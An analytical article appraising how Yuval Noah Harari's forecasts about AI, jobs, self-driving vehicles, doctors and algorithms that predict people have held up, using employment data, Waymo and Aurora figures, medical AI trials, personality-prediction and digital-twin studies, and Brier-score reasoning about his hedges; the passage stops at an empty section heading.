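# Yuval Noah Harari's AI forecasts and how they have held up

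## What Harari forecast and how to score it

Yuval Noah Harari (born 1976) is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He trained as a medievalist and military historian and became famous with *Sapiens* (English edition 2014), a history of the human species. He turned to the future, and especially to artificial intelligence (AI), in *Homo Deus* (2016), *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) and *Nexus* (2024), and in many talks and interviews.

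Harari's early forecasts were about work and self-knowledge. He predicted that machines would do people's jobs better than people do, creating a "useless class" of people who are not just unemployed but unemployable. He also predicted that algorithms (step-by-step procedures for calculating or deciding) would come to know people better than people know themselves. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he said more about culture and politics, and about AI as an agent that makes decisions and acts by itself, rather than a tool that a person operates.

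### The main forecasts by date

- September 2016, on stage in London: a useless class "as a distant possibility", with brain surgeons in it as well as taxi drivers. The account comes from Richard Smith, in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*. No deadline.
- 2016, *Homo Deus*: "we might witness the creation of a massive new unworking class". The sentence also appears in an extract, Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*. Deadline: the 21st century. Hedge: "might".
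- 2016, the same extract: most of what children learn at school "will probably be irrelevant by the time they are 40". For a ten-year-old of 2016 that means 2046. Hedge: "probably".
- February 2017, a New York talk, in Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017): people disagreed only over whether it would take "five years, 10 years, or 15 years" for self-driving vehicles to multiply, and these "will push all the taxi drivers, truck drivers, and bus drivers" out of work. Deadline: 2022 to 2032 for the vehicles, none for the jobs. No hedge on "will".
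- The same talk, on medicine: work for some doctors "but maybe not for the vast majority of them". No deadline. Hedge: "maybe".
- The same talk, on body sensors that would let Amazon record a reader's reaction to each sentence of a book: this "probably will be possible in five to ten years". Deadline: 2022 to 2027. Hedge: "probably".
- February 2017, an interview with TIME: given enough data and computing power, "you can create an algorithm that understands humans better than they understand themselves". No deadline, and a condition in place of a hedge.
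- 2017, an essay for the journal *Nature*: AI "will change almost every line of work" (Harari, in *Reboot for the AI revolution*). No deadline, no hedge.
- March 2018, a New York Times event: automation could create a "global useless class", as de Freytas-Tamura (2018) reported in *What's next for humanity*. No deadline. Hedge: "could", in the reporter's paraphrase.
- 2018: technology "might soon push billions of humans out of the job market" (Harari (2018), in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*). Deadline: "soon". Hedge: "might".
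- 2018, the same book, as copied in a reader's notes on *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*: by 2050 "even the idea of a profession for life might seem antediluvian". Hedge: "might".
- March 2023, an essay with two technology critics: "By 2028, the U.S. presidential race might no longer be run by humans" (Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*). Hedge: "might".
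- April 2023, an essay for *The Economist*: "in the coming decades" people might find themselves "living inside the dreams of an alien intelligence" (Harari, in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*). Hedge: "might".
- July 2023, a United Nations summit in Geneva: if people cannot tell real humans from fake ones, "trust will collapse, and with it, at least free society" (Fortune (2023)). No deadline. Firm, but conditional.
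- 2024: it is "quite likely" that in the 2028 US election "AIs will already play a bigger role than humans". The wording comes from a prediction tracker, Boys Who Cried AI's *Yuval Noah Harari*.
- 2024, an interview about *Nexus*: AI, "not a tool, but an alien agent", will take over human systems from within (Harari and Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*). No deadline, no hedge, though this is the language of the headlines and may be an editor's.
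- October 2026, a London event: "Everything made of words will be taken over by AI" (The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026)). No hedge and no deadline. Asked how much time people had to act, he answered: "Nobody has any idea."

Harari hedges the same forecasts differently in different places, so selective quotation can make him look either reckless or prudent. In September 2016 he presented the useless class as a distant possibility, and two years later he said it might come "soon". The introduction to *21 Lessons* explains some of this, saying that *Homo Deus* took the perspective of "centuries and even millennia" and that the new book deals with more immediate crises. Not every reader had taken the earlier book that way. *Planet of the apps* (Thornhill, 2016), a review in the Financial Times, gave the time frame as "within centuries, if not decades". Harari's forecast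 about schooling is qualified with "probably" in the book, but in the TIME interview he said flatly that what a teenager learns will be "completely irrelevant" by 40.

### Organisms as algorithms

Under the early forecasts lies one argument, which Harari sets out in three steps.

1. Organisms are algorithms. Natural selection shaped every animal, humans included, into an assemblage of procedures for processing information.
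2. A calculation does not depend on the material that performs it. Two beads plus two beads make four on a wooden abacus and on a plastic one.
3. So there is no reason to think that living things can do anything that machines will never match or surpass.

He applies this to art as well. If a composer is an organic algorithm that recognises patterns, composing is no refuge.

If all three steps are correct, the argument shows that machines could write good novels, but not when they will. Its conclusion is equally consistent with their doing so in 2025 or in 2500, because none of the premises addresses how hard the right algorithm is to find or what it would cost to run.

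Harari offers other evidence for timing. He writes that experts' "for ever" often turns out to mean "no more than a decade or two", and cites facial recognition and truck driving, which two economists had listed in 2004 as safe from automation. But he chose both cases to show experts underrating machines, and a fair sample would also include technologies that arrived later than their promoters predicted. His better argument is that a machine can take a job without equalling a whole person. It needs only the few abilities the job demands, and a cardiologist works in a much narrower niche than a hunter-gatherer did. This makes replacement easier but gives no date. Harari also concedes that archaeologists are fairly safe, in part because nobody is likely to pay to automate them, so by his own account a machine that could do a job may still not get it.

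In *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022), the neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan disputed the first step. She argued that people are not mere algorithms, because a brain has a body, the body lives in a world, and living things keep changing that world as they act in it. She may well be right, but the forecasts about work could still hold, since a machine can drive a truck without being the same sort of thing as a truck driver. Her objection counts more against the claim that algorithms will read people's inner lives, because she also argues that nobody can infer an emotion from heart rate or blood pressure without knowing the context.

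### The scoring procedure

A scorer should start with Harari's own wording, from a book or full transcript where one exists, because much of what circulates as his prophecy comes from somebody else. A New York Post article of March 2017 quotes him as saying "The GP is going to be extinct", but the line that truckers will "soon be replaced" is the reporter's. Harari also describes views that he does not quite adopt. *Homo Deus* discusses at length "Dataism", a creed that treats the universe as flows of data, and the *Nature* essay attributes the belief in a coming useless class to "some". A scorer should count such views for or against him only if he endorses them elsewhere.

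Next, the scorer identifies each forecast's deadline. "By 2028" can be used as written, but the scorer has to decide what "soon" means before looking at the result. For *21 Lessons*, a book about "the immediate future of human societies", ten years is a generous reading and puts the deadline at 2028.

The claim then divides into capability (can machines do it?), adoption (do people use them for it widely?) and consequence (did the social result follow?). In the 2017 sentence about drivers, the capability is a vehicle driving itself on a public road, the adoption is "more and more" such vehicles, and the consequence is drivers out of work. The five, ten or fifteen years apply to the adoption, so Harari did not set 2022 as a deadline for truckers to disappear. A fleet of robotaxis is not enough to prove him right either, because it doesn't show that drivers have lost their jobs.

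Each part then gets a verdict: borne out, partly borne out, not borne out so far, still open (the deadline has not arrived) or too vague to score. The parts of a single Harari forecast often get different verdicts.

Hedges need separate treatment, and a little arithmetic shows why. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

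(*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose Harari writes that something might happen, and it does not. If "might" means 30%, he scores 0.3² = 0.09, which is respectable. If it means 70%, he scores 0.7² = 0.49, which is far worse than answering 50%. If the event does happen, the two scores swap. Because "might" fits both readings and Harari never gave a number, the same sentence can count as good or bad forecasting.

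Harari's two statements about the 2028 election show how much a score depends on the probability assigned to each hedge. In 2023 he said humans "might" no longer run the race, and in 2024 he called it "quite likely" that AIs would have a bigger role in it than humans. The claims differ a little, but if a scorer assigns 30% to the first and 70% to the second and neither comes true, the second adds more than five times as much to his error score when errors are squared. Because the scorer, not Harari, chooses these numbers, a verdict in words, with the hedge quoted beside it, is more honest than a calculated average.

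### Whether he makes forecasts at all

In the section of *Homo Deus* called "The paradox of knowledge", Harari describes his prediction as "less of a prophecy and more a way of discussing our present choices" (Harari, in *We had better understand what is happening and make up our minds*). If the discussion leads people to choose differently and the prediction fails, he writes, "all the better". His example is Karl Marx, who predicted revolution in the leading industrial countries. Capitalists read Marx too, became frightened, improved workers' conditions and brought them into the political system, and the revolution never came to Britain, France or the United States.

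He is defending there the prediction that humankind will strive for immortality, bliss and divinity, which has little to do with jobs or elections. But he extends the disclaimer to everything in the book, calling its predictions "an invitation to change the future". He made a similar point in a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, published by Edge, saying that he liked "the kind of science that broadens the horizons". Some reviewers accepted this. *More Than Human*, a review in The American Scholar, called *Homo Deus* "not a book of prophecy". But the Publishers Weekly review noted that Harari claimed to offer "possibilities rather than prophecies" and yet had built a strong case for one very specific outcome.

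A critic in the journal New Politics argued that this mismatch leaves Harari with a dilemma. Harari says that most of his scenarios are "just speculation" and that nobody has any idea how the world will look in 2050. Yet he also makes predictions with no hedge at all, such as this one about algorithms in *21 Lessons*: "Soon they will monitor all your steps, all your breaths, all your heartbeats". The critic concluded that either the future is unknowable and the books are amateur science fiction, or Harari is claiming to be an oracle. Those are not the only options, because a person can hold that the future is uncertain and still think some outcomes likelier than others, as weather forecasters do. But the critic quotes Harari accurately, and Harari's flat "will" statements can be tested despite the disclaimers.

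The Marx defence works only if somebody can say who read the forecast, what they did about it, and how that prevented the outcome, as Harari does for the capitalists. Otherwise he would get credit whether or not the event he forecast happened. If truck drivers keep their jobs because the technology came late, nobody heeded a warning, and the forecast was just early or wrong.

Harari does make forecasts, although he said at the Carnegie Council that the contents of his talk "are not forecasts". A few minutes later, answering a question about the Middle East, he said he could predict "with a lot of assurance" that AI would change the job market fundamentally in the 21st century, and added, "This is a prediction I'm willing to stand behind." This is close to the least informative forecast on his list, because it allows the rest of the century and does not define "fundamental". Harari thinks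 "the really big things" are easier to predict than the smaller ones, which is true in the sense that big claims stated loosely are hard to get wrong.

The claims worth testing are narrower. Harari forecast self-driving vehicles by 2032 at the latest, with almost no hedge, and body sensors by 2027, with a "probably". His forecast about schooling also has a date and a hedge, but nobody can settle it before the 2040s. His forecast about the 2028 election can be scored within two years, provided somebody first decides what a "bigger role" means. He nearly always attaches a "might" or a "could" to his best-known idea, the useless class, which makes it a warning. It can still be tested by whether there are large numbers of people whom no employer wants for any task.

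### Two judgements of the man

Narayanan's complaint in Current Affairs covers more than algorithms. She calls Harari a "science populist", a gifted storyteller who sacrifices accuracy for sensation and presents speculation as certainty. Her best evidence about his forecasting concerns disease. In *Homo Deus* he judged it "likely" that major epidemics would go on endangering humankind "only if humankind itself creates them", in the service of some ruthless ideology. By the time she wrote, in July 2022, the official death toll from COVID-19 had passed six million, and she concluded that he "could not have been more wrong". That overstates the error, because he said only "likely". If that is read as 70%, his Brier score is 0.49, whereas a forecaster who was certain would have scored 1, the worst possible. It was still a bad miss on a question where he had committed himself. Among his AI forecasts,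 her charge of false certainty is fair to the sentence about drivers but unfair to most of what he has said about the useless class.

She made forecasts of her own. She wrote that algorithms would not take all the jobs or rule the world "anytime soon (if at all)", and she quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who called cognitive autonomy in machines "stuff of science fiction" for the foreseeable future. The first forecast still stands. She was writing four months before ChatGPT, and the second looks much less safe now that companies have AI agents work on long tasks with little supervision.

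The journalist Carole Cadwalladr reached nearly the opposite view. Introducing the October 2026 conversation in The Nerve, she described herself as "pretty sceptical of AI doomers", but recalled interviewing Harari in 2015 and wrote that he "correctly diagnosed the threat Silicon Valley posed way back then". She was hosting him that week and did not quote what he had said in 2015, so her praise is more a general endorsement than an assessment of specific forecasts. It is still relevant to Narayanan's charge that Harari repeats the technology industry's own story. The two judgements are largely compatible, because Harari mostly accepted the industry's claims about what its machines would be able to do, as Narayanan objects, but disagreed with it about what they would do to people.

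## Forecasts about work: drivers, doctors and the "useless class"

Harari bases his forecasts about work on the argument that a machine only has to outperform people at the few abilities a job requires. In the *Homo Deus* extract, he says that "99 percent of human qualities and abilities" are not needed for most modern jobs. Elsewhere he adds that people have only two kinds of ability to sell, physical and cognitive. When machines took over physical work, people moved into cognitive work, and he knows of no third kind they could move to once machines compete there too.

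In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for The Atlantic, Harari (2018) gives a reason to expect automation to replace whole professions all at once. Computers can share information directly, which he calls connectivity, and their owners can change all of them together, which he calls updatability. Two human drivers who meet at a junction may misread each other, but two self-driving cars could act as parts of a single algorithm. If the World Health Organization identifies a new disease, nobody can teach every human doctor about it overnight, but an update could reach billions of AI doctors "within a split second". He argued that in some lines of work it might therefore make sense to replace everybody, even while some humans still do the job better than the machine.

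### Drivers

In *Yuval Harari*, an edited podcast interview, Harari told the journalist Ezra Klein that it was "easy" to create a self-driving car better than a human taxi driver. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has done so on city streets, though it took many years and a great deal of money. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo counted 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same five metropolitan areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Quartz (2026) reported that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the comparison covers a restricted kind of driving.

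Waymo's cars have done worse on freeways. On 5 November 2026 three of them drove into a construction closure near San Francisco, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city it serves. Similar mistakes in May had led to a software recall of 3,871 vehicles. Harari had written that self-driving cars would know all the traffic regulations and never disobey them on purpose. He may be right that they won't disobey on purpose, but he left out a drawback of connectivity. Cars that run the same software are liable to make the same mistakes, so a fault on one road can halt a service in fifteen cities.

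Waymo's cars also still need human help. In California, remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per hundred rides, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of the regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Driverless taxis are in real use, but on a small scale. Waymo operates in 15 US cities and, according to Nusca (2026) in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, gives more than half a million rides a week. FutureSearch traced the company's weekly figure from 250,000 in April 2025 to 500,000 in late March 2026 and found no higher official number since. Waymo's California rides in September were still 50% above the year before, though its cars drove nearly half of their third-quarter miles there without a passenger. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in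 the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. In China, Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service had passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025.

Trucks are further behind, although *Homo Deus* said Google and Tesla were already "making it happen". Waymo shelved its truck programme in 2023. Aurora, now the American leader, had driven 440,000 miles with its autonomous trucks by June 2026, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). It planned to have 200 driverless trucks in service by the end of the year, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 中财网. The haulier Hirschbach intends to add 500 in 2027 and 2028. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported that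 Aurora's manufacturing partner was aiming for a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026.

Self-driving vehicles are multiplying within the period Harari allowed in February 2017, so that part of his forecast has held up, at least for taxis. His forecast that drivers would lose their jobs has not held up so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers in May 2016 and more than 2 million in May 2024. The later count predates Aurora's commercial service, which began in 2025, but 200 trucks are one for every 10,000 of those drivers. Robotaxis have taken more work. If a full-time driver gives 80 to 100 rides a week, Waymo does the work of 5,000 or 6,000 people. That would matter to drivers in San Francisco or Phoenix but would hardly register in national statistics. Paxton describes haulage firms as struggling to hire, which is close to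 the opposite of what Harari expected.

### Doctors

Harari told the *New York Post* in March 2017 that "the GP is going to be extinct". He was more careful in *Nature* that year, writing that physicians who diagnose known diseases and give familiar treatments "will probably be replaced by AI doctors", and that the savings would pay for more medical researchers. He thought nurses' jobs were much safer. According to a review of his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* by BIEN, a network that promotes research on basic income, he argues that nursing is harder to automate because it mixes physical work with personal relationships, and that caring for people could become the most common human job.

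Harari's example of an AI doctor in *Homo Deus* was Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then sold it as an adviser on cancer treatment. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it without using it on patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described some of Watson's treatment recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect". By 2022, when IBM sold most of its health data business to an investment firm, the forecast looked like a failure.

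Other AI systems later succeeded at diagnosis where Watson had failed. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into a step-by-step exercise in which the doctor or the AI had to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. Microsoft's system got 80% right in its standard form and 85.5% in its most accurate form, while the 21 practising physicians averaged 20%. The physicians worked without colleagues, search engines or reference books, so the gap overstates the difference in an actual clinic, but it is still very large. These results bear out Harari's forecast about AI's ability to diagnose, for cases that somebody has already put into words.

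Clinics mostly use such systems alongside a doctor. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, followed 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where an AI model checked clinicians' notes and warned them of likely mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The largest trial, which Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026, covered about 106,000 women who attended breast screening in Sweden. With AI support, radiologists found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, against 73.8% when two radiologists read the images without it. The AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas, and a radiologist still read every one. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload, so AI could reduce the demand for radiologists without replacing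 any of them outright. But so far hospitals have been short of radiologists and have had other uses for the time saved.

Harari's forecast about the replacement of doctors has not been borne out so far. From 2015 to 2025, the number of fully qualified general practitioners (GPs) in England, counted as full-time equivalents, stayed between 27,000 and 30,000, and the usual complaint was that there were too few. Harari's own reasoning may explain why. He argued that a machine can take over a job that uses only a narrow range of human abilities once it outperforms people in that range, but diagnosis turned out to be only part of a GP's work. The GP also examines bodies, persuades patients to take their pills, and answers to a regulator when something goes wrong. His comparison with nurses looks sound as a ranking of which job is harder to automate, since no machine does a nurse's physical work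 on an ordinary ward, but it remains untested as a forecast about employment because neither profession has shrunk.

### What the 47% measured

For the job market as a whole, Harari relied on *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne placed 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. Harari reports a "99 percent probability" that by 2033 telemarketers and insurance underwriters "will lose their jobs to algorithms", and gives probabilities of 97% for cashiers and 94% for waiters.

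Frey and Osborne estimated which occupations could be automated, but Harari presented their results as a forecast of which would be, with a fixed deadline. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on whether computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on those labels, using nine measures of what a job requires, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. The percentage for each occupation is the probability that it belongs in the automatable group. High risk meant "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They expressly declined to estimate how many jobs machines would take.

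Nor do the nine measures include profit, which Harari gives as one reason for the low figure of 0.7% for archaeologists.

Telemarketers are the best case for his reading. The US employed more than 200,000 of them in 2013 and fewer than 100,000 ten years later. Thirteen of the twenty years have now passed. A steady decline to zero by 2033 would leave 35% of the 2013 workforce today, but technologies often spread slowly at first and then speed up, so a forecast that lags at year thirteen can still come true by year twenty. Most of the fall in telemarketing jobs came before AI could hold a convincing telephone conversation. It also has causes other than algorithms, including cheap call centres abroad and people no longer answering calls from unknown numbers.

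Insurance underwriters had the same 99% score, and the US had more than 100,000 of them in both 2012 and 2023. The two occupations went in different directions, which is unsurprising if the score measures only what machines could do. Harari's version has a 2033 deadline, so it could still come true. For underwriters, that would require a collapse in employment that had not begun ten years after Frey and Osborne wrote.

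### Looking for the useless class

Klein objected that the American economy had replaced lost jobs before. A huge proportion of Americans farmed in 1900 and very few did by 2000, but the economy had found work for the rest, much of it less obviously useful than growing food. He argued that people decide what they value, and they value other people. He goes to a human yoga teacher, for example, even though a computer could teach him. Harari replied that computers would soon read a patient's or a pupil's emotions better than any human could, so human warmth would not protect such jobs. He added that a farm worker who lost his job could take a low-skilled one in a factory, but a 50-year-old taxi driver would find it very difficult to become a yoga teacher.

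The second reply is much better. The first misses Klein's point, because someone who wants a human teacher may not care whether a machine reads faces more accurately. Harari half conceded this in a later talk. According to the Nordic Business Forum's summary, he observed that a machine could easily recite a wedding service and print the certificate, yet priests seem safe. Retraining is a real obstacle, and it lasts a long time for the people affected even when the economy as a whole adjusts.

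The unemployment rate is a poor test of Harari's "useless class" forecast because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work, who are the people he means. The share of working-age people who have a job is a better measure. Among Americans aged 25 to 54, it was above 80% at the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, compared with about 78% in 2016, when *Homo Deus* appeared. Unemployment was about 4.4% at the end of 2025.

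Young workers in some occupations did worse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. From late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, even after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment of software developers in that age group fell nearly 20% from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found nothing comparable in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. Both findings can be true, since an employer can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's hours. Failing to get a first job as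 a programmer also does not make a beginner unemployable.

AI's effects on work could grow as more businesses adopt it. A quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026.

Harari's deadlines vary with his wording. In The Atlantic he wrote that a useless class "might emerge" by 2050, partly because people would lack the mental stamina to keep retraining. It is too early to judge that forecast. In *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?*, Worrall (2018) asked him to explain his forecast in *21 Lessons* that "billions" of workers would "soon" be pushed out of their jobs. This one is at greater risk of proving wrong. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so "billions" means more than half of them. If "soon" means within ten years, they would have to lose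 their jobs by 2028.

### Offices before roads

AI affected office work and coding before it affected driving, and Harari foresaw part of that order. In the Nordic Business Forum talk, he said that a computer can beat the world chess champion far more easily than it can replace a waiter who clears and washes the dishes, and that people overrate how hard intellectual work is to automate. That was good judgement in the late 2010s, when most popular accounts of automation began with factories and trucks.

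He did not follow it through. The list he took from Frey and Osborne gives waiters a 94% chance of automation, construction labourers 88% and carpenters 72%, which contradicts what he said about dishwashing. It omits programmers, although Frey and Osborne had put application software developers at about 4%. His example of a new profession that a displaced insurance agent would struggle to enter was designing virtual worlds, which consists of producing code and images, though he added that algorithms might outdo humans there too. He expected routine and low-skilled work to go first and creative, expert work to grow for "a few more decades", but the payroll evidence shows the first losses among young graduates in a skilled trade.

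### Teams of humans and machines

Harari expected those new expert jobs to depend on cooperation between humans and AI. In his Atlantic essay he predicted that a person paired with an AI would probably do better than either alone. He based this on chess, where for some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a human with a computer could beat a computer alone. He also recognized that this advantage had not lasted. In December 2017 Google's AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess in four hours, played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a champion program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. By then human partners had little left to add, and Harari warned that the same might happen in medicine, policing and banking.

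The economist Jason Collins (2018), in *A New Useless Class?*, thought even the hopeful half of the forecast was too optimistic. He argued that most people were worse at chess than computers decades before Kasparov lost, so they would have done better to let the computer play without their help. In the research he knew, people given an algorithm's advice were more likely to worsen its performance than to improve it. He also asked how long the rare experts who did add something would continue to do so.

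Later experiments mostly support him. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Teaming up helped when the human was the stronger of the two and hurt when the AI was. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 physicians to diagnose written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, barely above the 74% of those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

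The Nairobi and Swedish results do not support Harari's forecast that human-AI teams would outperform AI alone for decades, because both studies compared teams with humans alone and neither tested AI alone. The evidence does support the claim that humans with AI can outperform humans without it. But teams outperform AI alone only on tasks that people still do better than AI.

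## The forecast that algorithms would know people better than they know themselves

In its strong form, Harari's forecast is that an outside system with enough data on a person's body and behaviour will predict her choices better than she can. Authority will then pass to that system, and people will ask it what to study, whom to marry and how to vote. In his 2017 talk at the Carnegie Council, Harari said that the algorithm would only have to beat the average human, and that people "make terrible mistakes in the most important decisions of their lives". He gave the example of a driver who ignores Google Maps, gets stuck in traffic and follows its directions the next time.

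Google Maps is a poor comparison for an algorithm that advises people on marriage, though. A driver learns within the hour whether the app was right, but nobody can find out how a marriage they didn't enter would have gone. If people let machines make such decisions, they will need a reason other than a proven record.

### The formula and the sensors

Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, gave the World Economic Forum a formula for this power:

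B × C × D = AHH!

In Harari's formula, B × C × D = AHH, B is biological knowledge, C is computing power, D is data, and AHH is the ability to hack humans, meaning to predict and manipulate people better than they understand themselves. Because the terms are multiplied, a value near zero for any one of them leaves almost no ability to hack. Harari uses this to explain why the Gestapo and the KGB never managed it, since nobody in their day understood enough biology or had enough computing power. The formula has no units, so nobody can calculate with it, but by using it Harari commits himself to the view that hacking humans will require biological knowledge.

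This is why he expected sensors on the body to matter most. A therapist judges a patient's mood from voice, face and posture, and software can learn to do the same. A sensor would also measure what no observer can see, such as blood pressure and brain activity, and would reveal feelings a person was hiding. In the Davos speech he imagined North Korea in twenty years, where a citizen claps and smiles as the leader speaks, but the bracelet he has to wear detects that he is angry.

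Harari said without hedging that "soon" some corporations and governments "will be able to systematically hack all the people", but he said only that algorithms "might" tell people where to work and whom to marry. If "soon" again means ten years, the deadline for the first forecast is 2030.

### What the Facebook study compared

Harari's main evidence in *Homo Deus* was a study of Facebook Likes, the clicks users make to show approval of a band, a film or a page. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) recruited 86,220 volunteers, who filled in a 100-item questionnaire that scored them on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers then built a statistical model that predicted those scores from Likes. Volunteers who liked Salvador Dalí, for instance, tended to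 score high on openness. Thousands of the volunteers also had a friend or relative fill in a 10-item form about them.

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that a prediction accounts for, which is about 31% for the model and 24% for the friends. The model did better than the friends but left more than two thirds of the variation unexplained.

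According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the algorithm needed ten Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, so a spouse would typically still have been more accurate.

All these comparisons treated people's descriptions of themselves as the correct answers. If a woman described herself as calm and her husband knew that she wasn't, his accurate answer would lower his score. A machine with a perfect score would only have reproduced her own answers, so no result on this test could show that it knew her better than she knew herself.

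Youyou and colleagues also tested how well each set of personality scores predicted other things about the volunteers, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The model's scores did better than the friends' ratings and, for some outcomes, better than the person's own questionnaire scores. This result supports Harari, but the model outperformed a personality questionnaire, which is only an indirect way to find out something like whether a person takes drugs. The volunteers already knew that about themselves. In *Homo Deus*, Harari wrote that participants had judged matters such as their own substance use less accurately than the algorithm, but the researchers had only compared predictions based on two sets of personality scores.

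The researchers also suggested that people might consult such a system about careers and partners. Youyou told the university that people might "augment their own intuitions and judgments" this way, which is much milder than transferring authority to the system.

### Simulating one person at a time

Language models have made a harder test possible. A researcher gives a model a long record of one person, tells it to answer as that person would, and compares its answers with the person's own. A model used this way is often called a digital twin.

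*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) published the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used those answers to build digital twins of the respondents, then put new questions to both the people and their twins. Its 19 studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged 0.20, which means the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

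Their accuracy scores sound much better until one looks at the baselines. Peng and colleagues measured how close each answer came to the real one, with 1 as a perfect match:

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 |

Most people are fairly close to average on most questions, so a model can score well by guessing a near-average answer for everyone. The 500 answers added almost no accuracy beyond what age, sex, politics and similar details provided, although they helped somewhat in ranking people against one another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for models that infer personality from a person's writing. Most models' predictions stayed close to what they would have predicted for anyone,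 with GPT-4 a partial exception.

Park, Zou and colleagues got much better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views. The participants then answered surveys, played economic games for real money, and repeated the questions and games two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 simulates the participants.

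Always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. A simulation given only demographic facts was right 60.4% of the time, and one given the interview and the other survey answers was right 72.8%. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so the second simulation closed two thirds of the gap between always choosing the most common answer and the participants' own consistency.

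The two teams' results probably differ partly because of the newer model and partly because of the questions. Park and colleagues mostly tested the kind of attitudes people discuss in a long interview. They estimate that the transcripts contain the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions, and that the answers to about four in ten more could be inferred from them. When the participants had to decide what to do with money, the simulations lost their advantage. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with the fullest record missed their choices by 0.29 on average. Guessing the group's average would have missed by 0.28, and the participants' own later choices differed from their original ones by 0.21.

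Harari's forecast was about choices, so the games count for more than the survey. That evidence does not so far support the claim that machines predict people better than people predict themselves. Even these studies do not quite run the test he described, in which a person and a machine would both forecast the person's decision and the researcher would compare the forecasts with what she did. Answering the same question twice measures consistency, and a person can state the same intention both times and still fail to carry it out. Harari could still be right about the decisions that people are worst at foreseeing.

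### Persuasion with and without a file

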